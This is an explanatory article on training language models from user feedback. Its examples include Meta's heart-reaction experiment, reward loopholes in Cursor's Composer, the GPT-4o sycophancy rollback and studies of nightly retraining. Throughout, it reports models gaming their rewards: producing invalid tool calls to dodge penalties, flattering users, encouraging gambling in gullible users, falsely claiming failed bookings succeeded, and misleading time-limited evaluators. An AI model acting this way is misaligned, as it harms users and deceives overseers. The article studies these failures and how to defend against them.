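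The 30% to 40% figure applies only to prompts in which the user is wrong, and it describes general-purpose reward models, not the users of any product. Users may be more biased than these models. Shapira and colleagues offer an untested conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers, because someone with a false belief will judge answers by that belief. Users always judge answers to their own prompts, although they may also find out that a wrong answer doesn't work.

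A reward model may score correction higher than agreement even if most people prefer agreement. Training on comparisons usually treats the difference between two rewards as the logarithm of the odds that people prefer the first answer. Suppose that in nine comparisons out of ten, people prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time, but in the tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous, they prefer it only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of all votes, but its average reward is about 0.1 lower because the rare strong objections outweigh the many mild preferences. A thumbs-up doesn't record the strength of a preference, since a user who narrowly prefers a flattering answer presses the same button as one who loves it.

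### More hearts and more goodbyes

Meta's experiment with heart reactions tested the argument on real users. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three used the same helpfulness and safety rewards, weighted 0.7 and 0.3, but each put a different weight on predicted hearts. In each round of training, the model wrote four answers to a prompt and learned from the one with the highest reward, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The researchers then randomly assigned users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

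| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts per 100,000 messages | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 110 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 128 | −16% | 2.8% |

Across ten earlier chatbot versions, none of them trained to earn hearts, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate at which users gave hearts. Training against the reward model led users to give more hearts, but it also changed the answers in unintended ways. Both heart-trained versions ended their answers with about half as many follow-up questions and scored lower on safety. The more strongly trained one sometimes included a goodbye in every message. One trained model answered a greeting with "It was nice chatting with you" and wished the user a wonderful day.

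The model learned to say goodbye from training data in which messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. Training could not distinguish a pleasant ending from a premature one because both used the same words.

Goodbyes explain little of the increase in hearts. The version with the highest weight used "bye" in about 2,080 more messages per 100,000. If each of those messages was twice as likely as average to receive a heart, they would account for only two or three of the 28 extra hearts. Most of the rest probably came from a more cheerful tone, since message length hardly changed. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual company, where a cheerful tone may be part of what the user wants.

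The results don't show that most of the extra hearts came from gaming. The helpfulness score came from a model trained on annotators' preferences, so some of the 16% drop may reflect a difference in taste between annotators and users. But the heart model was also poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so training on it did little to prevent cheerful but false answers. In their introduction, Han and colleagues say the 28% gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which their own results contradict. They prefer the version with the lower weight.

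### Two loopholes in Cursor's reward

Coding assistants have less to gain from charming users, but their rewards can have other loopholes. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor extended Tab's training cycle to its coding agent, Composer. Each cycle takes about five hours and includes tests to check that the new version isn't worse. It uses billions of tokens of interactions, nearly all with the current version. Jackson and colleagues say older data would increase the risk of over-optimisation.

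Cursor reports the results of a comparison between versions of Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits by the agent that remain in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages from users | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

These are modest improvements on useful measures, since an edit that stays in the code is better evidence of quality than one the user merely accepted. But Cursor gives no sample sizes and doesn't make clear whether the first two changes are relative or in percentage points.

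During training, Cursor's model Composer learned two ways to avoid low rewards. One was to write invalid tool calls, which are the formatted instructions it uses to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to produce them on tasks it was likely to fail, avoiding a negative reward. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns −1 and a discarded example counts as 0. Attempting a task with a probability p of success then earns 2p − 1 on average, so an invalid call is the better choice whenever p is below 50%. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

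The second loophole was asking clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a question instead. Sometimes a question is the right response, just as silence is sometimes right for Cursor Tab. But the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking and start editing, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the fall and changed the reward.

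Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more opportunities to exploit the reward, but argue that real users also make exploits harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas users trying to finish their work will object, so each exploit works like a bug report. They add that if the reward "truly captures what users want", raising it must produce a better model.

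That condition is the point in dispute, and the two loopholes support the argument only weakly. Cursor discarded the broken tool calls before training, so users' annoyance with them couldn't affect the reward. It found the second problem by monitoring how often Composer edited code. Users' objections can correct a model only if users notice the fault and the reward includes their reaction. Meta's users gave more hearts to the version with the most unnecessary goodbyes, so they didn't correct it. The argument is stronger for programming, where a failed task is hard to overlook, than for conversation.

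The second loophole also makes the versions harder to compare, because a model that avoids risky edits will have a larger share of its edits remain in the code, even if it does less work. Cursor says it stabilised this behaviour, but the published comparison doesn't include how many edits each version attempted.

### Finding the users who can be won over

Composer learned which tasks to avoid, and Williams and colleagues tested whether a model could also learn which users to exploit. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model, talk to simulated users. A language model played each user and rated the conversation from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then updated Llama with KTO, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

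| Type of conversation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling | To encourage the habit |
| Advice about a risky choice | A good experience after taking the risk | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse extreme views |
| Booking a ticket | A booking that seemed to go well | To claim success when the booking had failed |

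These behaviours appeared after a few rounds of training, although the starting model rarely showed most of them. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned them too.

At first, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having most users reward good advice. A short profile described these users as independent and the rest as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when the second group made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in that group and gave the others suitable advice.

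An example shows why the reward favours such targeting. Suppose encouragement earns 1 from the 2% and −1 from everyone else, while good advice earns 0. Encouraging everyone earns −0.96 on average. A model that can tell the two groups apart can encourage only the 2% and give everyone else good advice, which earns 0.02 on average, slightly more than the 0 it would earn by giving everyone good advice.

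The model could learn to target gullible users without being told they were gullible. In one variation, half of the users could be won over, and their profiles differed from the others' only in that they liked red instead of blue. The model learned to target them even faster than when their profiles included the word "gullible", perhaps because the word had made it more careful. In another variation, both groups had identical opening messages, so the model had to infer the difference from what users wrote next. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who could be won over and 20% of conversations with the others.

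The experiments are good evidence that a model can recognise susceptible users and that ordinary training is enough to make it exploit them. They aren't evidence about how many such users exist, because Williams and colleagues chose what the simulated users would reward. The researchers acknowledge that some details were unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always failed and risky choices that were designed to turn out well. Real products do provide similar cues about users, though, especially if they store user profiles. Paid annotators are harder to target, because a model usually has no information about who will judge its answers.

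Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. The first, mixing general safety examples into the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. The second used GPT-4o-mini to judge each conversation and remove harmful ones before training. They tested four versions of this filter: a plain instruction, a list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and one that turned rejected conversations into negative examples. The filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but none was consistently best.

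The filters failed in two ways. In the therapy and political conversations, they removed most of the harmful examples, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking conversations, they stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. The judge missed this subtler behaviour even though it had access to the failed booking attempts and its instructions described hiding errors as deception.

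Standard tests missed much of the damage. Training often had no effect on scores for sycophancy and toxicity, and when only 2% of users could be won over, the scores were the same as before training. Adding safety examples improved the scores but did not remove the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations. The model's written reasoning was not a reliable check either, because in it the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

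### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company added instructions late on 27 April to reduce the problem and began restoring the earlier version the next day. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

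OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gives a fuller and more cautious explanation. The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early assessment was that each may have contributed to sycophancy when combined with the others.

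OpenAI believed that, together, the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. ChatGPT's memory of users also makes sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it does so broadly. To measure how much the thumbs ratings contributed, the company would have had to train the same update without them, and the statement doesn't report such a test.

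OpenAI's review process failed to prevent the release. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company chose to rely on the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

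The trial with users was a weak check, and a less independent one than the expert testers, because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. According to OpenAI, such trials track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers, and patterns of use. If training teaches a model to win thumbs-ups by agreeing with users, the model will look better in a trial that counts thumbs-ups.

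The *New York Times* later interviewed more than 40 current and former employees and reported a sharper internal disagreement. According to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but others overruled it when trials showed that users kept coming back. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, citing the same reporting, adds that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success. OpenAI's account emphasises that users liked the model and doesn't mention return rates specifically.

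OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to expert testers and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also committed to holding back a model with behavioural problems even if a trial with users went well.

### Sycophancy since the rollback

The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI later scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and made the score part of the training reward. On a fixed set of test conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early trials, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

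The fixed test is less convincing if OpenAI used the same scoring method for training and testing, because a model can learn to win approval from an automatic judge, just as it can from a user. The system card doesn't make clear whether OpenAI did this. The trial figures are better evidence because they come from real conversations, but they also depend on the company's own definition of sycophancy.

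Two independent studies have also found improvements, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises an October 2026 report in the *Wall Street Journal*. One, by researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London, found GPT-5.2 much safer than GPT-4o. The other, by the non-profit laboratory Transluce, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. These newer models differ from GPT-4o in many ways, so the studies don't isolate the effect of handling user feedback differently.

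OpenAI still learns from users. GPT-5 launched with a router, a component that decides which model should answer a request. The router's training signals include when users switch models, how often they prefer an answer, and measured correctness, which doesn't depend on whether the user was pleased.

Many users remained attached to GPT-4o, and when OpenAI tried to replace it with GPT-5 in August 2025, their protests led the company to restore it for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired the model in February 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that the company had trained updates to GPT-4o on millions of choices users made between answers. The article attributes both the model's popularity and its dangers to its tendency to form emotional bonds with people by mirroring and encouraging them. Some users credit the model with helping them through a crisis,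 while lawsuits allege that it contributed to serious harm. Those allegations don't establish what caused the harm, but strong approval is not enough to show that a model is good for its users.

### Combining rewards

The simplest remedy is to balance user approval against other rewards, but the result depends on their weights. Suppose a flattering answer loses 0.2 on an accuracy reward and gains 0.6 in approval. If accuracy has a weight of 1, the flattering answer gets a higher total reward whenever approval has a weight above one-third. Adding a reward signal can therefore weaken a safeguard that no one has changed, as OpenAI believes happened with GPT-4o.

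The other rewards also have to score the same answers as the reward for hearts. Han and colleagues used a separate set of prompts for each reward, so the helpfulness reward didn't score the conversations in which the model was learning to earn hearts. They suggest counting predicted hearts only when an answer also has a high helpfulness score. Predicted hearts then couldn't make up for an unhelpful goodbye, though the model could still exploit errors in the helpfulness score.

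Shapira and colleagues propose a narrower correction, which subtracts a penalty from any answer that agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that prevents training from increasing agreement:

penalty = (1/s) × log (m_agree / m_correct)

Here m_agree and m_correct are the averages of e^(s × r) over the starting model's agreeing and correcting answers. If the formula gives a negative number, no penalty is needed. In the earlier example, the penalty is zero at a strength of 1 and about 1.0 at a strength of 3, where it brings agreement down from 83% to the original 20%. Even with this penalty, more than 99% of the agreeing answers would contain lavish praise, compared with 5% before training.

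The penalty requires a reliable way to detect false beliefs and agreement with them. Shapira and colleagues warn that neutral answers are hard to distinguish from mild endorsements, and that a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its mistakes. They haven't tested the penalty in training, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a program chose the best of several answers.

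### Limiting drift from the starting model

A limit on drift keeps the strength s small. In the example, stopping at a strength of 1 would leave agreement at 15%, below where it started. But the developer can't tell from the reward where to stop. Han and colleagues used a drift penalty, and their model still produced the goodbyes. They found that trying several weights on the heart reward effectively limited the problem, because people could read the answers and reject the version that had gone too far.

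Drift limits are a poor defence against targeting. If a model changes its behaviour for only 2% of users, its average drift is one-fiftieth of what it would be if it made the same change for everyone. The average gain in reward shrinks by the same factor, so the limit is no stricter for those users than if everyone were like them. A developer who monitored only the average drift might not notice the change.

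### Waiting for longer-term results

Longer-term measures could help where an answer feels good at first but turns out badly. Cursor's measure of edits that remain in the code is one example. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Han and colleagues suggest retention and trust as future signals, but caution that retention is much harder to model because it depends on far more than one answer.

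A longer-term measure can still reward the wrong thing. Users may return because a chatbot helps them or because they have come to depend on it. If the reporting about GPT-4o is correct, OpenAI released the sycophantic update partly because of its high return rates, so training on return rates could have made the problem worse. Asking users a week later whether the advice had worked would measure helpfulness more directly, although few would probably reply.

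### Testing behaviour separately

Separate tests can measure behaviour that users reward or don't notice. Cursor found its falling edit rate this way, and OpenAI has added release tests for sycophancy. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes further tests for emotional reliance and for conversations with people who may be experiencing delusions or mania. The company built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the tests are more likely to reveal such faults than a general benchmark. A developer should keep at least some of these tests out of the reward, because a test is no longer an independent check once the model trains on it.

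Even a good test can miss behaviour aimed at a small group. If 2% of users can be won over, a random sample of 100 conversations includes two of them on average and has a 13% chance of including none. Testers can find targeting more efficiently by sending the same message with different user profiles and comparing the answers, as Williams and colleagues did. But testers have to guess which traits matter. In the experiment with favourite colours, they would have had to compare users who like red with users who like blue.

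## When users cannot see whether the work was done

Even without flattery, users can sincerely give a system misleading feedback because they don't know whether it did what they asked. Someone who buys running shoes through a shopping assistant can see the size, colour and price of the pair it chose, but a customer who asks an airline's assistant to move a flight to Friday sees only a message that the flight has moved. If the assistant never made the change, or charged the wrong card, the customer may thank it and discover the problem later, perhaps at the airport.

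The outcome can affect a user's reaction only through what the user saw. If a success and a failure look the same, users will react to both in the same way on average, and no analysis of those reactions could tell the two apart. A reaction can't contain more information about the outcome than the user's observations did, a limit that information theorists call the data-processing inequality.

Suppose an assistant handles 100 requests to change a flight:

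| What the assistant does | Conversations | Customers who approve |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the flight and says so | 40 | 90% |
| Fails, but says it changed the flight | 30 | 90% |
| Fails and admits it | 30 | 20% |

Training on approval will make honest admissions rarer, but it does not reward real changes more than false claims. If the admissions disappear and the ratio of real changes to false claims stays the same, approval rises from 69% to 90%, false claims rise from 30% to 43% of conversations, and real changes rise from 40% to 57%. A developer who counted only successes would therefore think that training was working.

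### How mistakes compound between updates

A system that trains every night learns from attempts made by the version trained the night before. A mistake in one night's training data therefore affects the next day's attempts, which supply the next night's data.

Suppose a judge, which may be a program, a model or a user, accepts some of the day's attempts, and training makes the model reproduce the mix that the judge accepted. If the judge accepts a share a of successful attempts and a share b of failed ones, each update changes the odds of success (successes divided by failures) to

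new odds = old odds × a / b

For a model that starts with a success rate of 25%, three updates would have these effects:

| Successes accepted (a) | Failures accepted (b) | After one update | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 40% | 40% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 20% | 60% | 10% | 4% | 1% |

The model improves only if a is larger than b, which means that Youden's index, here J = a − b, is positive.

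Real training doesn't reproduce the mix of accepted attempts exactly, and both shares change as the model changes. The formula also ignores chance. If a strict judge accepts only three attempts in a night and one of them is wrong, a third of that night's training examples are wrong. A model that never succeeds at the start may keep failing, because even a perfect judge would have nothing to accept.

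### 127 runs of nightly training

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) reports 127 runs of this process. Most lasted 14 days, and the longest lasted a year. The models had 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Each day the model attempted 30 tasks, and simulated users reacted to the attempts. Each night it trained on the attempts a judge had accepted and on recent lessons from earlier nights. Training changed only an adapter, a small set of parameters added to the fixed original model.

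Most runs used the smaller model on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The model reads a request, searches and browses, and has 15 steps to buy something. Its score, from 0 to 100, measures how well its purchases match the requests on 50 tasks kept out of training. The first experiment compared four judges with no training at all, using five runs of each:

| Judge | Average score on day 7 | Average score on day 14 |
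|---|---|---|
| True outcome, from WebShop's own scoring | 62 | 63 |
| User's stated verdict, read without error | Not reported | 42 |
| The model itself | 55 | 27 |
| The model itself, given the user's words | 45 | 23 |
| None (no training) | Not reported | 14 |

Training on true outcomes raised the score from 13 to about 62 within a week and kept it there. Models that judged their own attempts learned almost as fast at first, then lost most of what they had gained. In year-long runs, models that judged themselves with the user's words peaked at 52 around day 6, fell to 15 by day 14 and ended the year at 5, while a single run on true outcomes ended at 61. Three adapters designed to protect earlier learning didn't stop the decline.

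Some of the decline may come from another difference between the conditions. With every judge except the true outcome, the model also got a second try at rejected tasks and was trained on preferences between the two tries.

### Polite thanks for a failed purchase

Kongsilp then replaced self-judgement with a separate model that reads the user's reaction but not what the assistant did. This feedback reader classifies each reaction as approval, disapproval or unclear, and the assistant learns nothing from unclear ones. Kongsilp built three versions. The basic reader learned from the labels in one collection of real conversations. The broader reader learned from a larger model's labels on six collections. The strict reader first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and scores it only if it is.

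| Feedback reader | Simulated users | Scores of the five runs on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Plain statements about the purchase | 34 to 59 in four runs, 6 in one |
| Broader | Polite, vague or blunt, like real people | 55 and 57 in two runs, 0 to 3 in three |
| Strict | The same as for the broader reader | 53 to 60 in four runs, 0 in one |

The broader reader ruined three runs on the first night by counting it as a success when users politely gave up. In one case, a shopper wanted men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the assistant bought nothing. The shopper replied "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The reader gave this its top score with 92% confidence, so the failed attempt became a lesson.

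On recorded reactions, the strict reader labelled 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, compared with 15.8% for the broader reader. Kongsilp built the strict reader after seeing this failure, and its labelling guide includes an almost identical message, so WebShop is not an independent test. Even so, one of the strict reader's five runs collapsed after learning from a single give-up on the first night.

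The other four runs with the strict reader stayed near the top for two weeks, then fell to between 36 and 44 on day 30 and between 9 and 22 on day 60. By then they were no better than models that judged themselves. No more than 10% of their lessons were failures, but they had only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 when lessons came from true outcomes.

Kongsilp doesn't know why the gains faded. One possibility is that the training repeated the same lessons too often. Each night's training reuses the latest 40 to 50 lessons, so a lesson stays in use for about three weeks at two new lessons a day, but only about two days at 20. Limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day would show whether having so few lessons causes the fading. Runs with the basic reader had even fewer lessons and kept their gains, but those runs ended after two weeks.

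### What the models learned and lost

Almost all of the model's improvement on WebShop, from 13 to 62, came from finishing more purchases, and none came from choosing better products. Before training, it bought something on only 19% of the test tasks and usually ran out of steps on the rest. After two weeks of training on true outcomes, it bought something on 99%. The average score for a purchase barely changed, from 67 to 63, so the overall score rose with the share of tasks that ended in a purchase (0.19 × 67 is about 13, and 0.99 × 63 is about 62).

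In the runs that collapsed, the model had mostly stopped buying. When the model politely gives up, it usually hasn't bought anything, so training on those responses teaches it not to buy. This may explain how one lesson could do so much damage. A skill that involves many separate decisions might take longer to learn and be harder to destroy.

Across 97 two-week runs, the share of failed attempts among the lessons had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the final score, where −1 would mean that more failures always went with a lower score. The correlation is partly circular, as Kongsilp points out, because a model that has collapsed produces only failures for the judge to accept. It also mostly reflects differences between judges. It weakens to −0.61 without the runs on true outcomes, and is weak among the self-judging runs.

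The first night gives better evidence, because all the models started at about the same level. In seven of the 20 two-week runs with a feedback reader, the model learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven runs ended with scores of 3 or less. Of the other 13 runs, only one ended below 28, and its model had never accepted a lesson.

### Customers who gave thanks for failures

WebShop's simulated shoppers always knew whether the purchase was right. For the last experiment, Kongsilp used τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service desk where the assistant changes bookings and orders in a database that the customer can't see. A language model plays the customer, and the benchmark checks the final state of the database to see whether the assistant succeeded. The assistant practised on airline and retail requests for 30 days, and its work was judged using either the strict reader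 or the true outcome. The tests also included telecom requests, which it never practised.

In about 80% of the conversations that the strict reader accepted, the assistant had failed but the customer thanked it. The reader was right that these customers were sincerely grateful, but they didn't know that the assistant had used the wrong payment method, broken a rule or missed a detail.

| Model and judge | Airline, day 0 to day 30 | Retail | Telecom |
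|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, true outcome | 28% to 35% | 11% to 6% | 32% to 10% |
| 1.7 billion parameters, strict reader | 25% to 2% | 11% to 3% | 33% to 8% |
| 0.6 billion parameters, true outcome | 32% to 32% | 5% to 5% | 32% to 12% |
| 0.6 billion parameters, strict reader | 35% to 35% | 5% to 5% | 31% to 17% |

The clearest damage was to the larger model's work for the airline. In airline conversations recorded before any training, the reader found approval after 6% of successes and 30% of failures (J = −0.24), which may explain the damage. One likely reason for this pattern is that some airline requests should be refused, and customers seldom appreciate refusals. In retail conversations from before training, the reader found approval after 50% of successes and 6% of failures (J = 0.44). The compounding formula would predict improvement there, but the larger model's retail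 score fell from 11% to 3%, a change small enough to be chance.

The strict reader can't have caused all of the decline, because models trained on true outcomes also got worse overall. About three-quarters of their lessons came from the airline, where small models succeed most often, so training may have narrowed their skills. Each average covers only three runs, and Kongsilp didn't include an untrained model for comparison. The smaller model scored higher overall after training with the strict reader than after training on true outcomes, perhaps because it learned from so few conversations.

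*Learning through Discernment* is a single-author preprint about small models and simulated customers. It is good evidence that a few bad lessons can ruin nightly training, and that reading customers accurately doesn't help when they are misinformed. But a larger model might judge its own work better, and real customers may give clear verdicts more or less often than simulated ones.

### Evaluators with three minutes to check

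People can have the same problem when they could see the evidence but lack the time to examine it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with paid evaluators. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

One model was trained to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. The story model's reward came from either a general reward model trained on users' preferences or one trained on judgements of similar arguments. The programming model received a reward if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. Evaluators then had three minutes to check each answer against a story of about 5,000 tokens, or ten minutes to check each program.

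| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers hardly changed. The story model had learned to invent more convincing evidence and argue more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few simple tests evaluators made up. Evaluators used the full three minutes on stories both before and after training and spent slightly longer on programs after it, so they didn't put in less effort. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, correctness improved and wrong answers misled evaluators far less often.

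Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later re-examined the training in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious faults. The code cut each story to roughly a tenth of the average story length before the answering model received it. According to GPT-4o, between 86% and 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't receive any of the story. The answering model therefore could seldom find the right answer, and the reward models could score only how convincing the argument sounded.

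Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full story, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it didn't fall as the reward rose. Access to the story made a large difference, but it doesn't explain all of the original result.

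The re-examination covered only one of the three settings, and it didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. It also accepts that training on people's approval can create an incentive to mislead them. The original study is now weak evidence about ordinary training with paid annotators, who would normally have the material they need. It is more relevant to products whose users can't see that material, because its faulty set-up accidentally reproduced their situation.

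### Six rounds with people who could see the result

Repeated training can work well when users know what they want and can see what they got. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) tested this with a game in which a person and a model both see ten abstract shapes. The person knows which three to five are the targets and describes them. The model selects or deselects shapes, and the person sees each choice and responds with a message such as "good" or "try again". The pair has 20 turns to select exactly the target shapes.

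After each round of about 330 games, Chen and colleagues used the original version of the model to label which choices in the conversations had drawn approval, then trained the playing model on those choices. Over six rounds, its win rate rose from 31% to 82%. They also brought back the untrained model in the last round to check whether people had become better at the game. It won 33% of its games, so nearly all of the improvement came from training.

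The feedback reader was also stable. In every round, when it detected approval, human annotators judged the person to be satisfied or at least neutral more than 90% of the time. The success rate still stalled in the fourth and fifth rounds before rising again.

Besides letting people see the result, the method limited the damage that one bad round could do. In the most successful version, each round trained a model from scratch on the original human examples and the approved choices from all rounds so far. A few false approvals would be a small part of that training data, whereas in Kongsilp's runs they could be most of the first night's training data. Another version kept training the previous round's model, which deteriorated and began to produce invalid moves. That version also used a different loss, KTO, so the experiment doesn't show which difference caused the decline.

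The game was a favourable case for learning from feedback. The players were paid crowdworkers, each message concerned a choice they had just seen, and the model needed to learn only one task. Chen and colleagues warn that the model probably lost some of its other abilities.

### Simulated users who know the answer

Simulated users often know more than real ones would. *MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well systems learn from accumulated feedback, using 11 datasets that include legal, academic and writing tasks. A system first answers training requests and receives written comments, likes, dislikes and signals such as the user copying text. It then answers new requests using its record of that feedback. The systems tested, including several designed to store and retrieve past experience, made poor use of the feedback.

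In MemoryBench, the simulated user's reaction to a task with a known answer depends on how the system's output compares with that answer. A high score might produce a "like". Every simulated user therefore has a reliable view of the outcome, as the hidden reference translations provided in the early Heidelberg experiments. A system that learned well on MemoryBench might still fail with customers who can't check its work.

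Ai and colleagues asked annotators to compare the simulated comments with human ones, and the annotators had difficulty telling them apart. This is evidence that the wording is realistic, but it doesn't establish that a real user would have noticed the same mistakes. A more realistic simulation would show the user only what the product shows, and separately record whether the task succeeded. τ²-bench does this, so Kongsilp could count the failed tasks for which customers had said thank you.

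### Asking again once the outcome is known

If users will eventually find out what happened, a developer can wait until then to ask for a rating. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a quicker method that simulates the outcome and shows it to the evaluator before asking for feedback.

The main experiment used a shopping chatbot that could see all the features of three products. The customer, played by a language model, couldn't see them and had to rely on the chatbot's answers. One version of the training collected feedback immediately after the customer decided what to buy. The other first revealed whether the product met the customer's requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television. In both versions, the language model compared pairs of conversations to supply the training preferences.

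With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training, but purchases got worse. For example, the chatbot learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when none did. With feedback given after the outcome, both satisfaction and the quality of purchases rose.

Liang and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people recruited online. Each person received a shopping requirement, questioned one of the chatbots, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buying an unsuitable product had a utility of −1, and buying nothing had a utility of 0. The utility of buying a suitable product was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

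| Feedback used in training | First rating (out of 5) | Second rating | Average utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The chatbots' first ratings were almost the same, even though one chatbot's customers would, on average, have been better off buying nothing. A developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

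Liang and colleagues argue that simulated outcomes can help even when the simulator makes mistakes. If the simulator's input doesn't include the chatbot's words, the chatbot gains nothing by giving a customer false hopes about a product, because what it says can't change the simulator's prediction.

The simulator still needs the relevant facts, though. In this experiment, the products' true features were available. For the flight change, a simulator would need data on whether the assistant had changed the booking, and a developer with that data could reward the change directly. Simulation is therefore more useful for predicting how an outcome will affect someone than for finding out whether a task succeeded. The participants also weren't spending their own money or living with the product, so their second rating only approximated later experience.

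Waiting for real outcomes avoids these assumptions but delays the feedback. If a customer returns a product after 30 days and the model trains every night, the return applies to a version 30 updates out of date. The developer then faces the problems of logged data described earlier. Some mistakes are never discovered, such as a refund that broke the company's rules in the customer's favour.

### What each remedy can fix

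The remedies address two separate problems: misreading what users mean, and learning from users who don't know what happened.

| Remedy | Misread reactions | Outcomes the user can't see | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore unclear reactions | Fewer of them | No help | Few lessons |
| Keep the judge fixed | Prevents training from altering the judge | No help | The judge can't adapt |
| Ask later | May give a clearer verdict | Helps if the outcome has become visible | Delay and missing replies |
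| Check the outcome | Makes reading reactions unnecessary | Solves the problem where a check exists | Building a reliable check |

Ignoring unclear reactions is worthwhile when a wrong lesson does more harm than a missing one, as on Kongsilp's first nights. But the strict reader also ignored many sincere approvals, and its four surviving WebShop runs learned from only 10–13% of their own good attempts. A larger reader may not avoid this trade-off. The 32-billion-parameter model that labelled the strict reader's training data counted about half of the politely unhappy and sarcastic messages as approval, even though it had written those messages.

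A fixed judge's accuracy on a fixed task stays about the same. The basic reader correctly classified 82.6% of a set of recorded reactions on the first day of its runs and 82.8% on the last. New kinds of task are harder. When Kongsilp left one kind of task out of the broader reader's training and then tested the reader on it, the reader misclassified between 0.5% and 8.1% of disapproving reactions as approval, with the worst result on booking and ordering. So a developer needs to recheck even a fixed judge when the product changes.

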